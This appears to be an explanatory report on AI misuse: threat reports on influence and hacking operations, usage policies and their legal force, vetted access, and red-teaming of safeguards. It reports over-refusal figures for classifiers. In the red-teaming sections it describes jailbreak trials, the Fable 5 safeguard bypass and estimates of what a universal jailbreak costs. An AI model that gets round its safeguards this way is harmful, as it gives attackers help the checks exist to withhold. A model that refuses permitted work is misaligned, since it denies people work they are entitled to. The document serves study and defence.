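| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic | Writing and rewriting articles | Two |
| Pro-Awami League fake news | Anthropic | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Three |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Promotional posts | Three (lower end) |
| Rybar network | OpenAI | Batches of social media posts | Three (top end) |
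| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Four |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI | Internal reports | Five |

The French sites, which Anthropic traced to an advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of them drew little visible response. Dark Clark reached Category Five, although it used AI mostly for paperwork. The scale measures how far an operation spread by any means, so a high rating is not evidence that AI made the operation effective.

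A few lucky placements in the news can also raise the rating. In February, OpenAI described a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. The campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but it still reached the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites had published its articles.

### Faster work or new abilities

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that people were fitting AI into their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". A scam network apparently based in Cambodia was trying to work more efficiently and without errors. OpenAI's February 2026 report again found people combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Anthropic's September report, by contrast, describes hacking operations in which groups of AI agents targeted several victims at once, for hours or days, with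 little supervision.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of misuse. OpenAI's cases are mostly propaganda and fraud, which succeed only if a person believes something. An AI agent trying to break into a computer can tell immediately whether a step worked and try again by itself, which probably makes hacking easier to automate. Several of Anthropic's own influence cases are similar to what OpenAI described, with Claude taking over some of the writing and editing in an operation that people were already running.

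The two companies also agree that the underlying methods are old. Anthropic says none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. These methods now cost less to use because AI does work that used to require a well-funded team.

There is strong evidence that AI increases the speed and volume of misuse. Anthropic saw attackers complete some breaches in two to three hours. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. A consultant in Mali used Claude in place of an engineering team to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards.

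AI has also given some people abilities they lacked. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to run a recruitment campaign in Syrian dialect over several days. But a model's help does not guarantee success. A group in Yemen used Claude to do the work of software engineers on a guided rocket, and its test launch appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a usable weapon.

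There is much less evidence of abilities that nobody had before. The closest case is a group in China whose AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Skilled researchers were finding such flaws long before AI, so here too AI sped up something people could already do. Whether the ability is new or just faster may not matter much to defenders who have to fix the flaws.

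Threat reports cannot measure uplift directly, because that would require knowing what the same people would have done without AI. When Anthropic says that an operation would previously have needed a team, this is its investigators' informed judgement, which nobody has tested against a comparison group.

One of OpenAI's February cases gives some idea of the alternative. In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider programme had at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers.

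The people behind the campaign therefore still had other tools after ChatGPT refused to help. The campaign did poorly, and most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement. It might have done better with ChatGPT's help, although the Rybar posts suggest that accounts with large followings would have helped more than better writing.

### How misuse gets into a threat report

A case appears in a threat report only if the provider detects it, learns enough to describe it and decides to publish it. These steps skew the published cases in different directions. Suppose 900 careless hackers and 100 careful ones use a service, and the provider catches and bans 80% of the careless and 20% of the careful. Careful hackers make up 10% of the total but only 20 of the 740 banned, or less than 3%.

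Published case studies tend to include too many dramatic cases. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Studies of banned accounts, by contrast, are likely to include too few careful attackers.

Selection also affects the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of riskier accounts. With 832 accounts, a change that large is very unlikely to be chance, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it. Better detection could explain all of it. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones, the share would have risen by the same amount with no change in what users were doing. Guru and colleagues respond that more people were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. This is some evidence of a real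 change, though better detection of that activity would produce the same pattern.

The study also concludes that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but the rise it reports is in the share of a selected group, which could go up even while the number of hackers fell. It treats each of the 832 accounts as one actor, although the fake-news operator in Bangladesh had 29 accounts.

The total also can't be used as a rate of misuse. The 832 accounts are roughly one for every 300,000 of Claude's estimated monthly users, but the count excludes banned accounts with too little detail and everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

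Providers can't see some misuse at all. The Malian platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude but didn't stop the finished platform from working. Other providers may publish little because they have little misuse or because they don't look very hard for it, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

### What providers know about the damage

Anthropic says it cannot directly observe an influence operation once it goes live, and then relies on public sources and information from other companies. Because a provider can see an operation before that point, it can sometimes stop it before it reaches an audience, but it can then only guess how much harm it prevented.

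For fraud, the main evidence is often what the fraudsters write. OpenAI's February report describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. Its messages suggested that it was handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Similarly, Anthropic found a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform's own dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but a company selling such a service has a strong incentive to show its clients large numbers.

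Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that these updates provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories. They too may have exaggerated to their bosses, so each claim needs checking against what the outlets published.

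Hacking can leave firmer evidence, because an AI agent may handle the stolen files while the provider records its work. But a count of stolen records doesn't show how many people later suffered fraud, blackmail or arrest.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases, but they described the operations, not AI's contribution to them. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a method the Russian espionage group used against hotel guests. The FBI has publicly warned about fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims, a scam described in OpenAI's February report.

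## Terms of use and how they bind users

Most of the people whose accounts appear in those threat reports had agreed not to do what they did, because they had to accept the provider's terms to open an account. Anthropic has separate contracts for consumers and businesses but applies one usage policy to both.

### What the terms do

The usage policy defines misuse to include more than crime. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, which are legal in many places. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids sexually explicit content of any kind.

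The terms also give the provider a contractual right to act, and the threshold is low. Anthropic may warn users, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access, if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A provider can close an account without going to court, where it would need proof. The user's main protection is an appeal. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company reverses a penalty if the appeal succeeds. It may also give users its reasons, but users who don't receive them have little to argue against.

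Companies also notify users of monitoring. In its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, Google explains that automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse. Giving notice makes it easier for a company to answer users who object that someone read their messages, even though many people accept such notices without reading them.

The terms also pass duties on to API customers. Google (2025) made its cloud customers promise not to let their own end users misuse the service, and xAI's business agreement similarly makes customers responsible for third parties. Anthropic goes further and applies its usage policy directly to the end users of products built on Claude. It also holds whoever runs an agent responsible for the agent's actions.

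A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A student who has accepted only a homework app's terms may have no contractual obligation to the model's provider. The provider can instead enforce its rules through the app's maker, which risks losing access to the model and so has a reason to include the same rules in the app's terms and remove students who break them.

### Four usage policies compared

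The four policies below were all in force in early December 2026. OpenAI's took effect on November 20, and Anthropic's is dated November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's is its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The company behind Grok now publishes its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) under the name SpaceXSI.

| Forbidden use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
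|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Long list, including malware and break-ins "without authorization" | "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services | "hacking", with no further detail |
| Weapons | Conventional, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction | No separate rule | "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" |
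| Intimate images without consent | Banned, along with tools for making them | Banned | Banned | "Undressing or nudifying real persons" |
| Getting around safeguards | Banned without Anthropic's permission | Banned, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Banned | Banned except for official testers or with written consent |

Differences in detail matter most to people whose use is close to what a policy prohibits. Anthropic expressly permits security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, so a professional tester can tell what is allowed. SpaceXSI's policy uses only the word "hacking", which leaves the tester to guess whether authorized work is covered. Google's policy is also short, but it allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

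Companies seldom allow a use just because their lists of banned uses omit it. The Yemeni group's guided rocket would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on weapons, but Google could object to it under its bans on violence and illegal activity, and SpaceXSI under its ban on harming people. The bans on getting around safeguards can also deter outside researchers from testing those safeguards.

### What Klyman found in 2024

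In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman made the first broad comparison of such policies. He identified 127 separate prohibitions in the policies of 30 developers and recorded which developers included each one.

Of the 30 policies, Anthropic's named the most prohibited categories, with 69. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common categories, each appearing in 26 policies. Only 21 policies named child harm or child sexual abuse material, and only seven named weapons. These counts include only explicit wording. All 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, so the nine that did not name child abuse were not permitting it.

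The variety in developers' policies created a problem for cloud companies that host models from several developers. AWS distributed models from Anthropic and at least five other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 points. AWS would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies were using the tools available to enforce them.

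Even less was known about enforcement by the developers themselves. In a shorter article, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers had disclosed in 2023 how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification. By May 2024, ten of 14 had disclosed some general details, eight had said whether users could appeal, and seven whether they gave a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. The two groups of developers were different, so the figures are only a rough measure of how much disclosure improved.

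### What has changed since

Some enforcement is now documented, because the threat reports describe hundreds of banned accounts. The policies have changed too. Klyman listed xAI's open-weight model Grok-1 among the models with no usage policy, but by January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covered consumers, developers and businesses.

Anthropic merged its rules for businesses and consumers in June 2024, as described in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). Its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, which the company linked to the growing abilities of agents. Some rules have become looser. In 2024, Anthropic was one of nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning. Its current policy forbids deceiving voters but doesn't mention honest campaigning, which OpenAI still prohibits.

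OpenAI narrowed its rule on professional advice. The previous version of its *Usage policies* barred "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The new rule applies to people who build or offer tools that give others such advice. Google changed less, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the December 2024 rewrite as simpler language with no new rules and no change in enforcement.

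Developers still write these rules themselves. Klyman objected that nobody elected them to decide how a general-purpose technology may be used, and that they make those decisions largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks.

### What a rule achieves by itself

The Grok case shows that a rule can do little without other safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children when Grok published sexualised images of minors.

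Companies also write rules that they make no technical effort to enforce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their providers' terms prohibited such use. Determined abusers have even less reason to follow the terms, because someone who already risks prison for fraud is unlikely to be deterred by breaking a contract with a software company, and the usual penalty is losing an account that may be easy to replace.

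Klyman expects policies to restrain businesses, because they avoid legal risk, but not to change the average individual's behaviour much. He adds that most users have no interest in producing forbidden material anyway and may follow a clear rule.

Developers also use their policies as a specification when they build models. OpenAI removed some material that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests as if they violated its policy. Public rules also give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Journalists, for example, were able to report that Grok had violated xAI's own policy.

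Klyman is more critical of the way these policies shift responsibility to users. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, makes users cover any claims that others bring against Meta over their use of the models. That may be reasonable when the user is a spammer, but it makes little sense when a vulnerable person asks a chatbot for help and receives harmful material about self-harm.

Strict enforcement can also block legitimate uses. Llama 2's policy barred uses related to operating heavy machinery that risked death or injury but did not define heavy machinery, so it might have barred a company from using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Klyman also points to charities that try to make drug use less dangerous, which could violate rules against drug-related content.

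### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley, who write about American law, doubt that providers could win much in court. Providers can usually show that a contract exists, though. Most American courts accept online terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and a user who clicks "I agree" can't easily deny having accepted them. Terms hidden behind a link that users don't have to open are generally not binding. Courts treat a notice beside a sign-in button, which ChatGPT used, as somewhere between these two cases.

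A service that works without an account has more difficulty enforcing its terms. In 2024, a federal court rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken Meta's terms by collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach them without logging in.

Copyright raises more serious doubts. Software companies traditionally enforce a licence by threatening to sue for infringement if the customer breaks its conditions. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models write, since no human wrote it, or in the models' weights, the billions of numbers that an automated training process sets. A company would therefore have to rely on contract law alone.

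Contract claims come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A contract claim can survive if it depends on something that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying, but courts disagree about what qualifies. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which treated the user's agreement as enough. The federal appeals court in New York is stricter. It rejected a contract claim by the website Genius, which accused Google of copying material that Genius didn't own.

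This threatens some terms much more than others. A ban on using a model's answers to train a rival model is close to a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley think bans on impersonating people and writing malware are more likely to survive, because the first protects privacy and the second protects public safety. They would also welcome enforcement of such terms on policy grounds. But they warn that even these terms could be endangered by another line of cases, in which courts ask whether a contract undermines the purposes of copyright law.

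Anti-hacking law adds little to the force of terms of use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system do not violate the main federal hacking statute merely by using that access in a forbidden way. Some legal scholars argue that getting past a model's safeguards might still count as unauthorised access in some situations. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this argument works when the user has only rephrased a question.

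The companies have reasons to avoid suing over their terms. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have prohibited it, so a ruling that enforced online terms could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley wrote that no model creator had yet sought damages or a court order against someone who broke its terms.

Most enforcement does not require a court. Even Henderson and Lemley accept that OpenAI can refuse to serve anyone it likes. Their doubts about enforcing the terms in court matter more when a provider wants compensation, when the harmful material has passed to someone who never accepted the terms, or when the model is open-weight and there is no account to close. A hosted service can use its terms reasonably well to close accounts, even if they would not support a claim for damages.

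Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures distinguish good uses from bad ones. The new European ban on intimate images made without consent does this, because it applies regardless of a company's terms. California's AI Transparency Act instead relies on the kind of contract whose strength Henderson and Lemley question. It requires providers that license their systems to others to include a contract term protecting hidden labels in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the labels.

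Terms can also be too harsh on users. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, consumers give up the right to bring class actions where the law allows such a waiver. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, see limited potential in improving how users give consent. They focus instead on voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that include many unenforceable ones.

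### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

The closest thing to a test in court is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of the group collected customers' login credentials that had been exposed in public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, altered what the AI services would do and sold access to other people. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that the scheme produced nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

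The suit began in 2024 against unidentified defendants. Early in the case, the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. By February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, while others remained anonymous. The known results are the seizure and the naming of defendants, neither of which a ban could have achieved. No final judgment against the four appears to have been reported, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce in Iran.

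The defendants allegedly used stolen credentials to enter other people's accounts, which is much closer to ordinary hacking than to breaking a usage policy. A judge could therefore rule entirely for Microsoft without deciding the main question, which is whether the policy binds a paying customer who uses their own account to make the same images.

### Conditions of entry

Besides terms of use, which apply once a person has access to a service, a provider can set conditions of entry that decide who gets access. OpenAI once relied heavily on these conditions. Early developers using its services had to register their applications and, until October 2022, wait for approval. On November 9, 2022, the company dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring. It launched ChatGPT later that month.

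Regional blocks are the bluntest condition because they exclude everyone in a country, whatever they want the model for. Anthropic forbids customers to provide access in violation of its supported regions policy, and SpaceXSI forbids customers to offer its service where the company doesn't. Blocks are also fairly weak against a determined group, since a network address is poor evidence of location and an intermediary elsewhere can resell access. Anthropic also bans unauthorised resale, including services that pass other people's requests through an ordinary consumer subscription.

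Age checks mainly protect young users, so they do little to keep out adult fraudsters. They are also often weak. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) criticised Grok for poor age verification and rated its overall risk "unacceptable", while Apple's app store listed the app as suitable from age 13. Users can type a false date of birth, but a reliable check requires adults to prove their age too, usually with a document or a face scan.

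In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. Someone had to present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check makes it harder to replace a banned account, but it confirms only a person's identity.

Vetted access looks at the intended use as well. The current policies require approval in several situations:

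| Who | What they need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Security researchers using Claude | Acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Adjusted safeguards for work that would otherwise trigger a block |
| Life scientists using Claude | Acceptance into Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Adjusted safeguards in their field |
| Police, intelligence and national-security users of OpenAI | OpenAI's review and approval | Permission for the approved use only |
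| Businesses that give others direct access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's prior review and approval | Permission to provide that access |
| People testing Grok's safeguards | A place on an official red team, or written consent | Permission to try to get around them |

Each of Anthropic's programmes has its own eligibility criteria. Its usage policy describes legitimate security work as work in which the researcher owns the system, has the owner's permission, or is taking part in an authorised programme for reporting flaws. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what they plan to do, which safeguards they have and what they promise, and it may require written terms. In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring prior approval for a small group, businesses that resell access, four years after it dropped that requirement for developers in general.

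Anderljung and Hazell's test helps explain why providers don't vet everyone. If vetting stops 90% of misuse but also turns away 10% of legitimate use, its Targetedness Ratio is 9, and it is worthwhile only if the Value Ratio is above about 0.11. The ordinary chatbot in the earlier example had a Value Ratio of 0.004, far below that threshold. A tool for finding software flaws might do half as much harm through misuse as it does good. Its Value Ratio would then be 0.5, high enough to justify vetting.

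Checks on identity and credentials can turn away some legitimate users more than others. A security company can produce a contract with its client, and a university biologist has an employer to vouch for the work, but a self-taught researcher may have neither. A refugee may lack an accepted identity document, and journalists and dissidents may have good reasons not to hand theirs over. Defenders may want to help some of the people turned away, since independent researchers also find and report flaws. Anthropic notes that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has broken the rules.

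Verification can also make an account more valuable to a thief, because a provider that relaxes its safeguards for a verified user also relaxes them for anyone who obtains that user's credentials. The Storm-2139 group and the ShinyHunters affiliates both allegedly gained access through legitimate customers' accounts.

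## Red-teaming the safeguards

Someone with harmful aims who has an account, their own or stolen, still has to get the model to help. Providers use refusal training and classifiers to prevent that, and they red-team these safeguards to find out how well they work. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject, so its user has something close to a model with no safeguards.

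### How a test runs

A test starts with a particular harm and kind of attacker. The attacker in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts on the harm write a set of forbidden requests that covers the help such a person would need. The provider then recruits testers who are more skilled than the novice, gives them at least the same resources, and pays them well for success. It tracks how many requests each tester has gotten answered and how long that took.

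Grading is difficult because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a vague or useless answer. Graders therefore compare each answer with what the same model produces without safeguards. The provider then fixes the weaknesses and tests again. Clymer and colleagues would keep the testers' attempts out of the training data, apart from routine fixes, because a classifier trained on them could learn those testers' habits and look stronger than it is.

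### Capability and safeguards

A capability test uses a version of the model that answers every request. If that version gives no serious help with a weapon, it matters little whether the safeguards hold. A safeguard test is for a model that could help, and it measures how hard it is to get that help from the public version.

A model's safeguards can be bypassed even when testers have found no universal jailbreak, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outside bounty testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the model before its release and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic released it on June 9. Within three days, the American government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing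 how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. The safeguard had failed, but what it let through was widely available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been relaxed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and the model returned on July 1.

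Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks used in hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell software flaw would therefore have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

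Tests before release can still delay a launch, but they involve few people and last for a fixed period. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, can continue as long as the model is in use. Government testers often get more access than participants in either of these. Anthropic gave British and American government testers its classifiers' scores directly, so they could see how close each attempt came to getting past the classifiers.

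### Anthropic's two trials in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution.

Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants for a private bounty programme, and about 183 of them took an active part. Over two months, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in all.

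None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine contained more than six answers at that level of detail, and none contained more than five at full detail. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied more on exploiting the marking scheme than on exploiting the classifiers, so the scores probably overstate how useful the answers were. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, as only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

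The prototype was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, 4.4% of attacks on this version succeeded, compared with 86% on the same model without classifiers. The human testers' result therefore applies to the prototype, not to the version with the low refusal rate.

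The second trial was open to the public for a week in February 2025 and covered eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

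Public participants found in a week what the private testers had not found in two months, although the comparison is rough. The public trial had fewer questions, and an automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer counted. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

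The programmer Simon Willison objected to the private trial's goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer that making such a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got full answers to six of the ten questions. If ten steps each required a full answer, and the chance of getting one was 60% each time, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. That reasoning suits weapons far better than fraud, where one convincing letter may be enough, and it assumes that an attacker who gets stuck on one step cannot find help elsewhere.

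### The 2026 classifiers

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three successors. The first uses a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The second adds a low-compute classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The third, the production version, replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the model already produces as it writes.

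In this comparison, a weakness is high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the normal detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses that answered all eight | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
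| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing, which removes much of the financial reason for leaving such classifiers out. Anthropic also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 2025 design, as rebuilt for this comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop came from something other than the new architecture.

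The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes every request the classifiers would have refused, rightly or wrongly, so the share of requests wrongly refused can't be higher. Even at that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000 of them.

The evidence that the production version is stronger than the 2025 design is more limited. If the two were equally weak, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts on the production version, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The lack of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence, because at the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found none about a third of the time.

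Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which provides some protection. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science test, but it scored 32% and 49% under two of the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. The gap between those two scores worried them because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce the model's ability less.

### Expert time and the price of a jailbreak

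Bounty results depend on who takes part, so they are hard to compare over time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in this time between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the institute's Xander Davies put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

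The improvement was uneven. Davies said a model that took his team about five hours to defeat on biological misuse might take 10 minutes on other harms, because companies had invested in protecting a small set of subjects. Times also varied by provider, from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and a seven-hour attack takes a specialist one working day. Fraud is not among the most strongly protected subjects, so a fraudster may not need a specialist.

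For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI used software to combine publicly known techniques and run several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

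These prices are for a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models when it applied real expertise. A malicious user can also choose the weakest service, so Fable 5's strong safeguards do little to stop someone who would get nearly the same help from Grok.

Figures from late 2026 suggest that the strongest safeguards block most jailbreak attempts, but not all. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, a person who tried 20 times on the subject of biological weapons would have about a 45% chance of at least one success against Astra. However, one success is far from a universal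 jailbreak, and OpenAI may suspend the account before the twentieth attempt.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the version launched in October. In one set of the company's figures, which covers 26 models, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. Only 1,179 testers, about a quarter, had any success. This fits the earlier calculation in which a small skilled group accounts for most successful misuse.

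### From effort to risk

None of these measurements is an estimate of expected harm. Seven hours of expert work might deter nearly everyone who wants to make a weapon, or hardly anyone. Clymer and colleagues propose linking such measurements to expected harm through a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit.

The provider first adds up the time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Testers' results give the time needed to get each number of forbidden requests answered. A separate test measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the provider adds that time for every ban the testers would have received. The total is the attacker's delay. If someone would reach a given chance of success in 30 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes 60 days, they now need 90.

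The next step is to estimate how many people would make an attempt and how long each would persist. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for both. The added risk is then:

*Added risk = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage of a successful one, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. *p₁(t)* is the chance of success after time *t* with the safeguarded model, and *p₀(t)* is the chance with no AI model. The integral averages the difference between those chances over all attackers.

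In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 people a year try to make a weapon, and anyone who persists long enough has a 5% chance of success.

| | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.10 |

The unprotected model adds 0.46 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.06. The safeguards therefore remove about 87% of the added risk. Every one of them could eventually be defeated, but they work because many people give up before then.

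That estimate holds only until someone finds a better jailbreak, so the risk also depends on how quickly the provider responds. Clymer and colleagues assume that the provider keeps testing after release and can fix a serious weakness, or restrict access, within a month. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice needs a long time to turn the model's help into a weapon, so a month was fast enough. For comparison, Anthropic withdrew the Fable 5 model and restored it 19 days later with a new classifier. The risk that remains after the response is the residual risk, and the safety case succeeds if it stays below the limit.

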